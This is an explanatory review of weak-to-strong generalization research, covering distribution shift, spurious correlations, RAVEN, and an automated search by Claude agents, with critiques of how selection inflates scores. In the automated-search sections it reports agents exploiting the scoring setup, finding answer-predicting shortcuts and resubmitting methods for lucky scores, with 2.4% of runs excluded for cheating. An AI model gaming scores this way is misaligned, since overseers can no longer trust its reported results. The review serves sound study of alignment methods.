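Their other reply is the image experiment. The students were DINO models, which learn from images without labels, so their training had not included the category names, and they could not be prompted for an answer. With labels from AlexNet, the students still beat their supervisor by 4.1 and 7.6 points. The sampling error on 10,000 test images is about half a point, too small to explain the gains.

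The DINO experiment answers the strictest version of the objection, that students succeed only because they have already seen the answers. It is less convincing as a model of hidden knowledge. DINO was pretrained without labels, but on ImageNet, whose images people had chosen to fit the categories in the test. The students were also linear probes, and the experiment did not involve language.

Chess is a less direct test. GPT-4's pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, but the games record the moves people played, while solving the puzzles requires finding the best move. The answers were therefore less directly available than in a science quiz. PGR was also lower, as we would expect if the objection were right, but chess also differed in the number of epochs, the stopping rule and the type of label, so leakage may not be the cause.

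Open replications are at least as exposed to the problem. SciQ dates from 2017 and Llama 3 from 2024, so copies and discussions of the dataset had seven years to spread online. Few developers publish their pretraining data, so outsiders usually can't check. Wen and colleagues say they made sure that memorized pretraining data would not be enough to solve their tasks, and most of their baselines reached a PGR of only about 0.2. That is well below the usual figures for yes-or-no questions, but one of the three tasks is preference data, where PGR was low from the start.

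## What happens when the data shift

In most experiments so far, researchers split one dataset at random into parts for training the supervisor, training the student and testing. The supervisor therefore labels the same kind of data it was trained on, and the student is tested on that kind of data too.

A distribution shift can occur between the supervisor's training data and the student's, or between the student's training data and the test data. In the first case, the supervisor has to label examples unlike those it learned from, so its labels will probably get worse. In the second, the weak labels may be as good as before, but the student has to apply what it learned to unfamiliar examples. Burns and colleagues describe a form of the second shift called easy-to-hard generalization, in which supervisors can reliably label only the easy examples but the student also has to handle the hard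 ones. The reward-model study by Le and colleagues and Anthropic's sandbox both include tests on unfamiliar data.

### When the supervisor labels unfamiliar data

Jeon and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) tested what happens when a student's training data differ from its supervisor's. They evaluated each student on the same kind of data it was trained on.

The experiments used three image datasets. In iWildCam, the new photographs come from other camera sites. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides that may show tumors, the new slides come from another hospital. In FMoW, a set of satellite images, the new images come from another period. The supervisor was AlexNet, and the student was a DINO model with only a new final layer to train.

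For text, the supervisor learned to rate the product reviews of one group of Amazon customers and then labeled reviews by others. In a second text task, it learned from Indian medical exams and labeled questions from American ones. For preferences, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned which replies people find helpful, then judged which were harmless. Another supervisor learned to judge summaries, then judged how human-like a reply was. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on these judgments with DPO. Its score is a win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred its reply to one it gave before DPO training.

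These are the results for naive students, averaged over ten runs for images and three for text:

| Task and student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% | 0.04 |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 0.02 |
| FMoW | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% | −0.01 |
| Amazon, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 68.6% | 72.2% | 0.11 |
| Amazon, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 0.30 |
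| Amazon, Qwen2.5-14B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 75.7% | 0.50 |
| Medical exams, Meditron-7B | 25.7% | 26.0% | 27.6% | 0.18 |
| Medical exams, Meditron-70B | 25.7% | 27.6% | 36.4% | 0.18 |
| Helpful to harmless | 59.8% | 61.4% | 67.0% | 0.22 |
| Summaries to human-like | 57.5% | 67.9% | 83.0% | 0.41 |

The abstract says that naive training under a shift often makes the student worse than its supervisors, but this happened in only one of these ten comparisons, on FMoW, where the half-point difference is within the noise. The image results are still poor. The students recovered almost none of very large performance gaps, while the same pair of models had a PGR of 0.61 on ImageNet without a shift.

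The claim about worse students rests mainly on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with 19 types of artificial damage such as blur, noise and fog. The supervisor was again AlexNet, trained on clean images, and the student was a DINO ResNet-50. Averaged over two experiments, PGR was negative for 11 of the 19 types. It was negative for 6 types in the first experiment, which used the standard pretrained AlexNet, and for 14 in the second, which used five AlexNets whose final layers Jeon and colleagues had retrained. One of the 14 is fog, where the negative sign may be a mistake because the student's printed accuracy is slightly above the supervisor's. The losses were small, at most 1.7 points in the second experiment.

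The loss was larger when each supervisor was trained on photographs from different camera sites. On iWildCam, the naive student then averaged 48.4%, compared with 53.8% for the supervisors.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the shift itself and how much to the supervisor's low accuracy. With the standard AlexNet, PGR fell along with the supervisor's accuracy:

| Images | Supervisor accuracy | PGR |
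|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 56.3% | 0.74 |
| Changed color saturation | 45.7% | 0.44 |
| Elastic distortion | 40.2% | 0.20 |
| JPEG compression | 37.7% | 0.10 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.1% | −0.01 |

Whenever the supervisor's accuracy was below 30%, PGR was below 0.06. A student can learn little from labels that are 95% wrong, whatever caused the errors. Jeon and colleagues did not include a control with an equally inaccurate supervisor but no shift.

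The preference results for harmlessness are questionable because the paper gives the same supervisor win rate (59.82%) and ceiling (66.98%) with and without the shift, although the supervisors should have trained on different data. If the figures are right, the shift made almost no difference to naive students, whose PGR was 0.22 with it and 0.23 without it.

### How RAVEN weights its supervisors

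Jeon and colleagues wanted to make use of the spread among supervisors with different seeds, which is wide on unfamiliar data. If the student could tell which supervisor had coped best with the shift, it could rely on that one. Their method, RAVEN (robust adaptive weighting), tries to find out without true labels:

1. Train several supervisors, usually three, on the original data with true labels, changing only the seed.
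2. Have each supervisor label the student's training examples.
3. Train the student only on the examples where all supervisors choose the same answer, giving each supervisor equal weight. This warm-up takes 10%, 20% or 50% of the training.
4. Train on all the examples. The target is now a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions, and each update changes both the student and the weights.
5. After each update, raise any weight below 0.000001 to that value and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

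The supervisors themselves don't change. The weights move toward the supervisors that agree with the student, because cross-entropy is linear in the target and the loss therefore splits into one part for each supervisor:

loss = θ₁C₁ + θ₂C₂ + θ₃C₃

Here θ is a supervisor's weight and C is the cross-entropy between its predictions and the student's. Suppose three supervisors start with weights of one third each and have C values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 (far larger than in the paper) reduces their weights by 0.04, 0.05 and 0.09. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.36, 0.35 and 0.30, so the supervisor that disagrees most with the student has less weight than it started with.

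Agreement with the student is useful only if the student is already roughly right. Without the warm-up, the student could lower its loss by favoring whichever supervisor matches its first guesses. The paper's mathematical argument also assumes that the supervisors' combined prediction is usually close to the best supervisor's. If two supervisors make the same mistake and the third is right, the weights may move away from the third.

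In most runs, RAVEN gave the highest weight to the supervisor that was best on the new data. On the three image datasets, it averaged 52.0%, compared with 51.7% for students trained only on the best supervisor, which Jeon and colleagues had to identify with true labels. Much of RAVEN's advantage over naive students, which averaged 46.8%, comes from having more supervisors. Using three supervisors with fixed, equal weights raised the average to 49.8%, and the warm-up and learned weights added the remaining 2.2 points.

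### What "over 30%" means

Jeon and colleagues compared RAVEN with the following methods, leaving out those that don't suit preference training:

- naive training with one supervisor
- the confidence loss, and a version of it designed for image models
- bootstrapping through a medium-sized model
- an equal-weight average of several supervisors
- the Bayesian method of Cui and colleagues
- co-supervised learning, in which supervisors specialize in different parts of the data

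They write that RAVEN outperforms the alternatives by "over 30%" on shifted tasks. This is a relative increase in PGR over the best alternative. The improvement in the underlying scores is much smaller:

| Tasks | Relative increase in PGR | Increase in accuracy or win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 55% | 2.3 points |
| Text | 57% | 0.9 points |
| Preferences | 33% | 1.8 points |

For images, PGR rose from 0.104 with equal weights to 0.161 with RAVEN, so the best student still left 84% of the gap unclosed. The text figure is an average over five model pairs and depends heavily on one of them. Qwen2.5-7B's PGR on Amazon reviews rose from 0.33 to 0.86, an increase of 163%, while the average increase for the other four pairs was 31%. RAVEN also helped only a little on the damaged images. Its student beat the supervisors on 17 of the 19 types of damage, but PGR was above 0.1 on only two.

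The confidence loss raised average PGR on the shifted image tasks only from 0.018 to 0.028, and it did worse than naive training for all three students on Amazon reviews. Those students were barely better than their supervisors, which is when the loss is least likely to help. On ImageNet without a shift, the loss reached 68.3% with one supervisor, slightly more than RAVEN's 67.9% with three.

RAVEN trains the student without true labels, extra data for the supervisors, or information about which hospital or camera site an image came from. However, Jeon and colleagues set aside 10% of the new image data to choose among 192 possible combinations of learning rate, warm-up length and number of epochs. They don't say whether the labels for that 10% were true or weak. If the labels were true, some of RAVEN's advantage could come from information that would not be available in practice.

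All the results above come from the group that proposed RAVEN, which also wrote its own code for the equal-weight and Bayesian baselines. The study of spurious correlations below cites RAVEN but doesn't test it. An outside replication could start with Amazon reviews, where RAVEN's advantage was 1.2 and 2.4 points for the two smaller students, with standard deviations of about 0.1 over three runs.

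### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but isn't what makes the answer right. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the 4,795 training images show water birds on water or land birds on land. A classifier that looked only at the background would score 95% on the training images, but 50% on a test with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background.

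*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* examines what happens when the supervisor and the student see different shares of the minority, the images that break the pattern. The researchers derived a formula for a simplified regression problem. Write a for the minority share in the supervisor's training data, b for the share in the student's, and t for the share in the test. If the two models represent the groups in completely different ways and the student has plenty of weak labels, their errors are proportional to

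supervisor: p + (t − a)² × D

student: 1 + (b − a)² × D

The number p is at least 2 and is larger when the supervisor's representation of the groups is more complicated. D measures how far apart the groups are in that representation.

When the supervisor's and student's training data have the same share of minority examples (a = b), the student's second term is zero and the student always beats its supervisor, even if both were trained on heavily biased data. When the shares differ, the student can do worse. For example, with p = 3, D = 50, a balanced test set and a supervisor trained on 40% minority examples, the supervisor's error is 3.5. The student's error is 1 if its data also have 40% minority examples, but 5.5 if they have 10%. More weak labels would not help, because these errors are already calculated for a plentiful supply.

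According to the formula, a biased supervisor is better paired with equally biased data than with balanced data. The supervisor provides the labels, and they contain more systematic error the further the student's data are from the supervisor's own training data. This result is surprising because balanced data are the usual remedy for a spurious correlation.

To test this, the researchers used Waterbirds and three similar image datasets, in which age was correlated with gender, objects with backgrounds, and cats or dogs with indoor or outdoor scenes. They formed ten pairs from five pretrained image models and trained only the final layers. When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, raising the share of minority-group images in the student's data increased the student's lead over the supervisor in 36 of 40 combinations of dataset and model pair. When the supervisor was trained on biased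 data, moving the student from equally biased to balanced data reduced that lead in 32 of 40. When the supervisor's and student's data were equally biased, the student outperformed the supervisor on average on all four datasets. The 40 results are not independent because some pairs share a model, but the direction of both effects is clear.

The theory covers a narrower case than the experiments because it leaves out supervisors that are too weak for the task. It assumes that the supervisor could solve the task perfectly with enough true labels, so all its errors come from having too few examples.

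### Retraining on confident examples

The proposed fix, Enhanced-W2S, adds a second round of training. After naive training, the researchers keep the examples on which the student is most confident and retrain it on their weak labels with a different loss:

loss = (1 − f^q) / q

Here f is the probability the student gives to the weak label. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. A larger q reduces the influence of labels to which the student gives low probability. If f is 0.01, cross-entropy pushes the student toward the label with a strength of 0.99, while the new loss with q = 0.7 pushes with a strength of only 0.04.

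Enhanced-W2S improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of model pair, dataset and type of mismatch. The mean relative improvement over naive students was 7.0% on Waterbirds and ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the four datasets. A 7% relative improvement would take a student from 80% to 85.6%. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst of the four bird and background combinations rose by 21%.

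When the supervisor was biased, most of the benefit came from selecting examples. Retraining on all the examples gave average accuracies 2.7 to 5.1 points lower than the full method, while using ordinary cross-entropy lowered them by only 0.5 to 1.0 points. The confident examples were almost all from the majority, so selecting them made the student's data more like the supervisor's, in line with the theory's recommendation.

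The researchers also compared their method with the confidence loss on Waterbirds. Subtracting the differences they report shows that the confidence loss improved average accuracy by only 1% to 2% in relative terms. But it improved accuracy on the worst combination by about 6% with a balanced supervisor and 29% with a biased one.

The method doesn't require knowing which images belong to the minority. But the researchers tried up to 14 settings, and when they needed a validation set, they took it from the balanced test data. Building such a set requires knowing both the true labels and the groups. If they used it to choose the settings, someone without that information should expect smaller gains.

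### Whether claim 1 still holds

Both studies are consistent with the claim that naive students usually beat their supervisors. Burns and colleagues based that claim on experiments without a data shift, mostly on language tasks, and both studies also found gains when the supervisor and student saw the same kind of data. However, the two studies show that the claim can't be extended to unfamiliar data without testing. This matters because people supervising a superhuman model, the situation the original experiment imitates, would often have to judge work unlike anything they had learned to judge.

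The claim can still hold when supervisors and students see different kinds of data. In the experiments of Jeon and colleagues, students beat their supervisors in all seven text and preference comparisons with a shift. On Amazon reviews, the Llama student led its supervisor by 0.4 points with the shift and 0.5 without it, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student led by 1.4 points with the shift and 0.9 without it. PGR was lower with the shift mainly because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was more than twice as wide. However, the students had more training examples in the shifted version, which may have helped them.

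The Amazon shift was also mild. The supervisors scored only about 1.5 points lower on reviews from new customers than on those from familiar customers, whereas AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56% to about 5% on some of the damaged images. So the severity of the shift may matter more than whether the task involves text or images. Researchers could test this by training the same language model separately on two sets of weak labels for the same questions, one from a supervisor trained on that kind of question and one from a supervisor that wasn't, with both sets equally accurate overall. If the student gains less from the second supervisor's labels, the shift does harm beyond lowering label accuracy.

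## Automated search for better methods, and whether its gains transfer

People devised nearly all the methods above, and each group tested only a handful of versions. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues, from Anthropic and its fellows program, had AI agents devise and test methods instead. On chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, while two of the researchers had reached at most 0.23. The team then tried some of the agents' best methods on other data and on a much larger model, with mixed results.

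### How the search worked

The search took place in Anthropic's sandbox, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervising Qwen3-4B-Base. The data for its three tasks came from these sources:

| Task | Training data and similar test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 |
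| Code | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

Two of the paper's authors first spent seven days tuning four of the sandbox's baselines on chat preferences. Their best PGR was 0.23 across both the similar and the shifted test data.

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. Each worked in its own environment, where it could propose a method, write the code, train models and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The agents shared their findings on a forum and could download one another's code. They reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days. The work took 800 hours in total across the agents and cost about $18,000.

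The researchers gave each agent a different research direction, which they kept short and vague. One example, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 454*, was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation (drawing out what a model knows without any labels). Agents without separate directions soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as having the student train on its own answers. Anthropic reports that this group reached almost three times the human baseline, which would be a little below 0.69.

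The comparison with people is uneven. The two researchers spent a week tuning published methods, or 112 hours in total if each worked eight hours a day, while the agents had 800 hours and could invent new methods. So the study doesn't establish how well researchers would have done with the same freedom and time. The baseline is still a serious one, since few papers in this literature describe a week of tuning for their baselines.

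### Two of the discovered methods

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, whose PGRs on chat preferences range from 0.62 to 0.93, but don't say which method scored 0.97.

The EM posterior method, which scored 0.78, replaces each weak label with a compromise between the supervisor and the untrained strong model. EM stands for expectation-maximization, a standard way of alternating between guessing hidden labels and improving the model that produced the guesses. The method works like this:

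1. Ask the untrained strong model which of two replies is better. Repeat the question with several prompts and with the replies in both orders. Three prompts and two orders give six opinions, whose average is the model's view and whose spread indicates how stable that view is.
2. Estimate how reliable the supervisor is on each example. The estimate depends on the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's view, the stability of that view, and whether the two models agree. No true labels are involved. The method chooses the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.
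3. Combine the strong model's view with the weak label by Bayes' rule, which weights each according to its reliability. The result is a new soft label.
4. Train the student on the new labels. Then use the student's predictions to estimate the supervisor's reliability again and recompute the labels. Do this twice.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A a probability of 0.7 of being better, but the weak label says B. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time on examples like this, the new probability for A is

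(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

The new label therefore favors B, as the supervisor did. If the supervisor is right only 55% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.66 and the label switches to A.

In earlier experiments, students did not improve when they retrained on their own labels without a check. The EM posterior method has a kind of check, because it uses the weak label again each time it recomputes the labels. However, it applies Bayes' rule as if the two models' mistakes were unrelated after accounting for the features in step 2. If both models prefer longer replies, for instance, the method will count their agreement as evidence even though it comes from a shared bias.

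Overlap density, which scored 0.75, keeps the weak labels but drops half the examples. For each training example, it records the strong model's internal representation and calculates four scores:

- how well a simple probe, fitted to other examples, can predict the weak label from the representation
- how many of the most similar examples have the same weak label
- how many similar examples there are in the data at all
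- how close the supervisor's confidence is to a moderate level, around 89%

The last score penalizes labels that look like guesses and labels that are almost certain, on the theory that extreme confidence may come from a shortcut. The method adds up the four scores with adjustable weights, keeps the top half of the examples in each class, and trains the student on those.

The first two scores closely resemble EleutherAI's filters, which also used a probe and nearest neighbors on the strong model's activations and produced no consistent gain. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because EleutherAI dropped 10% of the labels instead of 50% and used different tasks and a different pair of models. It also relied on one main setting, while the agents could adjust their settings and check the PGR as often as they liked. Running overlap density with fixed weights on EleutherAI's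 21 datasets would help show which of these differences explain the different results.

The highest-scoring method that Wen and colleagues describe reaches 0.93. It combines a search for consistent answers in the strong model's activations with a training stage that rewards the student for giving the same answer when the two replies swap places. It trains 16 students with different seeds and averages their predictions after dropping the extremes. Averaging many models usually improves accuracy, whatever labels they were trained on. If the strong ceiling was a single model, some of the 0.93 comes from comparing an average of 16 students with one ceiling model. Averaging 16 ceiling models as well would make the comparison fair.

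### Transfer to mathematics and code

The researchers took two methods that the agents had found on chat preferences and applied them to the other two tasks. They could retune the settings, but not add or remove any part of a method. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

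Wen and colleagues attribute the failure on code to the second method's heavy reliance on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much worse on code than on mathematics. That description fits the EM posterior method, although they don't name the method they transferred. If they are right, the failure was predictable, because anyone with a few true labels for a new task could first measure the untrained model's accuracy and avoid the method where it is low.

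The 0.94 is impressive for a method designed on chat data, because the agents could not fit its design to mathematics. However, the transfer scores are somewhat too high if the researchers chose the new settings by looking at PGR on the new tasks. The mathematics and code tasks are also easier to solve in unintended ways. Wen and colleagues kept both out of the main search because agents had found patterns in the data that predicted answers well without the weak labels or the strong model's knowledge. A method designed on the chat task wasn't built to exploit such patterns, but a student could still learn them in training.

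Two methods are also too few to estimate how often discovered methods transfer. Both worked on mathematics but only one worked on code, which is consistent with a wide range of transfer rates. The best method lost half its PGR on code, so its PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences was a poor predictor of its performance on the new task, even with the same two models.

### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

In the last test, which changed much more at once than the earlier ones, Wen and colleagues applied the EM posterior method to Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial Anthropic model, using the company's own training systems and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Their best configuration improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

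Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' "most effective method", but Wen and colleagues identify it as the EM posterior method, whose PGR on chat preferences was 0.78, not 0.97. The best method may therefore never have been tried on the larger model. One method failed to show a clear gain in one trial, but news coverage made the result sound broader. The Decoder's headline begins *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and continues with the claim that the results "vanished in production".

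The researchers blame the first step of the method, in which they asked the model to choose between reply A and reply B with a single token. On the company's data, its preferences were too slight to correct many labels. In the earlier example, if the strong model gives reply A a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.7, the new probability for A is 0.20 with the reliable supervisor and 0.45 with the unreliable one. Both favor B, so the method never overrules the supervisor and only makes some of the weak labels less confident. The researchers suspect that they failed to bring out what the model knew. They hadn't tried letting it reason before answering, or scoring the probability of longer continuations.

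This explanation is plausible and easy to test, but several others fit the same result:

- The agents may have adapted the method to the two Qwen models and the HelpSteer data. Wen and colleagues say themselves that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure in the particular models and datasets.
- The method may work on small models only. The researchers note that the best ideas for a small model and a large one can differ in both directions.
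- The new implementation may have been worse than the original, since the team had to rebuild the method on different training systems.
- There may be a real gain that was too small to detect. The researchers don't give the size of the noise, so it is unclear how large an improvement the trial could have missed.

*The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside this field, gives some idea of how much implementation can matter. Ning, Zhong and colleagues had AI agents write many separate programs for each of several ideas about classifying tabular data. They selected promising ideas on one part of the data, then used another part to compare the best program for each idea with new programs for the same idea. In one setup, the selected programs beat the baseline by 0.48 points of accuracy and the new ones by only 0.10. In the other, which gave the agents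 more freedom, the figures were 0.80 and 0.35. A few tasks produced most of the difference between selected and new programs, which was only about 0.03 points on the typical task. So a rebuilt method usually performs about as well as the original, but occasionally does much worse.

The Sonnet trial changed the model, the data and the code together, so its result doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Changing one at a time would be more informative, starting with a test of the agents' own code on a second pair of open models.

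### How selection inflates the best score

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and the reported PGRs are the best results of a long search. Some of them will be too high for that reason alone.

Suppose an agent trains one method many times, changing only the seed, and reports the highest PGR. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected result is

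best score = average score + c × spread

where the spread is the standard deviation between runs and c depends only on the number of runs. This table gives the inflation for a spread of 0.05 in PGR, which is what one point of random variation in the student's accuracy produces when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points:

| Runs | c | Inflation in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.06 |
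| 20 | 1.87 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.16 |

The highest score from a method with a true PGR of 0.70 would be about 0.79 after 20 runs and 0.83 after 100. The first 20 runs inflate the score more than the next 980 do. The inflation is also proportional to the spread of the scores, so a search for the highest score favors unstable methods over stable ones with the same average.

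Measurements on other kinds of models match this calculation closely. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) trained random forests, which combine many randomized decision trees, on 1,965 datasets. Reporting the best of five seeds raised ROC AUC by 0.012 on average, and the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. The second figure is 2.2 times the first, as the values of c predict. Logistic regression showed no inflation, since it gives the same result with every seed.

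Picking the best of many equally good runs can't explain the jump in PGR from 0.23 to 0.97. The jump is 0.74, or about 15 times a spread of 0.05. For the best of 100 equally good runs to produce it, the spread would have to be about 0.30, which would have been obvious in the error bars of the hand-tuned methods. The agents must have found something that works on those test sets.

Selection matters much more for the order of the leading methods. The difference between 0.97 and 0.93 is smaller than a spread of 0.05, so it is weak evidence that the first method is better. How much of a winner's lead is real depends on how much the methods truly differ. If their true PGRs have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the noise is 0.05, about 90% of the winner's lead over the average method should survive a new test. The true differences may be about this large early in a search, when agents are trying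 very different ideas. Later, agents may be comparing small variants of one idea. If the true PGRs then have a standard deviation of only 0.02, most of the lead is luck, and about 14% of it should survive.

Some searches can also accumulate gains from selecting lucky results. Wen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent tried many seeds, used the best-scoring model to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. The table is therefore not an upper limit for this kind of search. Agents also exploited the scoring setup in other ways, and Anthropic says it disqualified those entries.

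Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions solved the problem only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With a looser limit, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

### Retesting the winners

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a paper from outside the weak-to-strong literature, compared two automated methods of searching for reinforcement learning reward functions. One was random search, and the other was CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that moves its guesses toward candidates that scored well. The search scored each candidate with three seeds per training task, and the researchers later retested the top three from each method with ten fresh seeds.

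On the retest, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower, by 0.096 to 0.179, while all three random-search finalists scored higher, by 0.022 to 0.108. The best CMA-ES candidate had led the best random one by 0.707 to 0.610 during the search, but random search led by 0.632 to 0.596 after the retest. Selecting candidates on noisy scores would produce the CMA-ES decline, but it doesn't explain why the random candidates improved. According to the paper, the new seeds may simply have given different results, and the researchers proposed the selection explanation after seeing the data. The retest still shows that three seeds were too few to choose between the two search methods.

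*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) builds a check against seed noise into its search, in which AI agents work on spacecraft control. The system first measures how much the score varies between seeds when nothing else changes. When an agent reports a new best result, the system reruns it with fresh seeds and reports the average of those reruns instead of the original score. It accepts the result only if that average beats the baseline by at least twice the measured noise.

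The same procedure would be feasible for the weak-to-strong methods. With a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, the average of ten fresh runs has a standard error of about 0.016. That is small enough to easily distinguish a PGR of 0.78 from a baseline of 0.23, but barely enough to distinguish 0.97 from 0.93. Each fine-tuning run in the sandbox takes less than two hours, although a method that trains 16 students would need 160 runs for ten repeats.

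Rerunning a method with fresh seeds can show whether its score depended on a lucky seed, but not whether the method suits the particular test questions. The agents kept whatever raised the score on those questions, so any such advantage would reappear in every rerun on the same test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring turned their test set into a validation set, which is used for choosing between models. They advise others to search across several domains and datasets, then test the resulting methods on entirely new datasets.

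A shifted test set is not an adequate substitute for a dataset that other people built for another purpose, which is less likely to share the training data's patterns. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited those patterns also did well on the shifted test set, because its harder problems contained them too.

### A search on several benchmarks

A later project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed this advice. Its agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in chat models, such as deception and flattery. The project tests whether a better-designed search finds methods that transfer, but it doesn't test whether the 2026 weak-to-strong methods work, because it involves no weak supervisor and no PGR.

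For each behavior, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Their score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten behaviors, and the methods the team chose for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the result did not generalize.

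This gives some support to the idea that a broader search produces more robust methods, and the Sonnet trial may have failed partly because the agents had searched on only one task. But this test was easier to pass, because the comparison was with an untrained model rather than a tuned baseline, and because moving to a model 4.7 times larger is a much smaller step than going from a 4-billion-parameter open model to Claude Sonnet 4.

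Chen and colleagues are also more explicit about selection, writing that the agents' best score is biased upward because it is the highest among roughly 150 scored methods. For 150 equal methods, c would be about 2.65. They used the hidden benchmark to choose methods for the larger models, then relied on a separate test of simulated conversations that had played no part in any choice. They excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating, which included resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

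Someone still has to decide whether a test differs enough from the search to show that the gains transfer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, cite the weak-to-strong project as an early example of agents working to improve an alignment score. They argue that at this stage people must judge whether the findings hold outside the experiment and whether the agents have improved the score without improving what it is supposed to measure. They also warn that results from AI agents can share errors because the agents have the same weights and training data. The nine agents in the weak-to-strong search were copies of one model and read one another's findings, so agreement among several of them on a method would be weaker evidence than agreement among several research groups.
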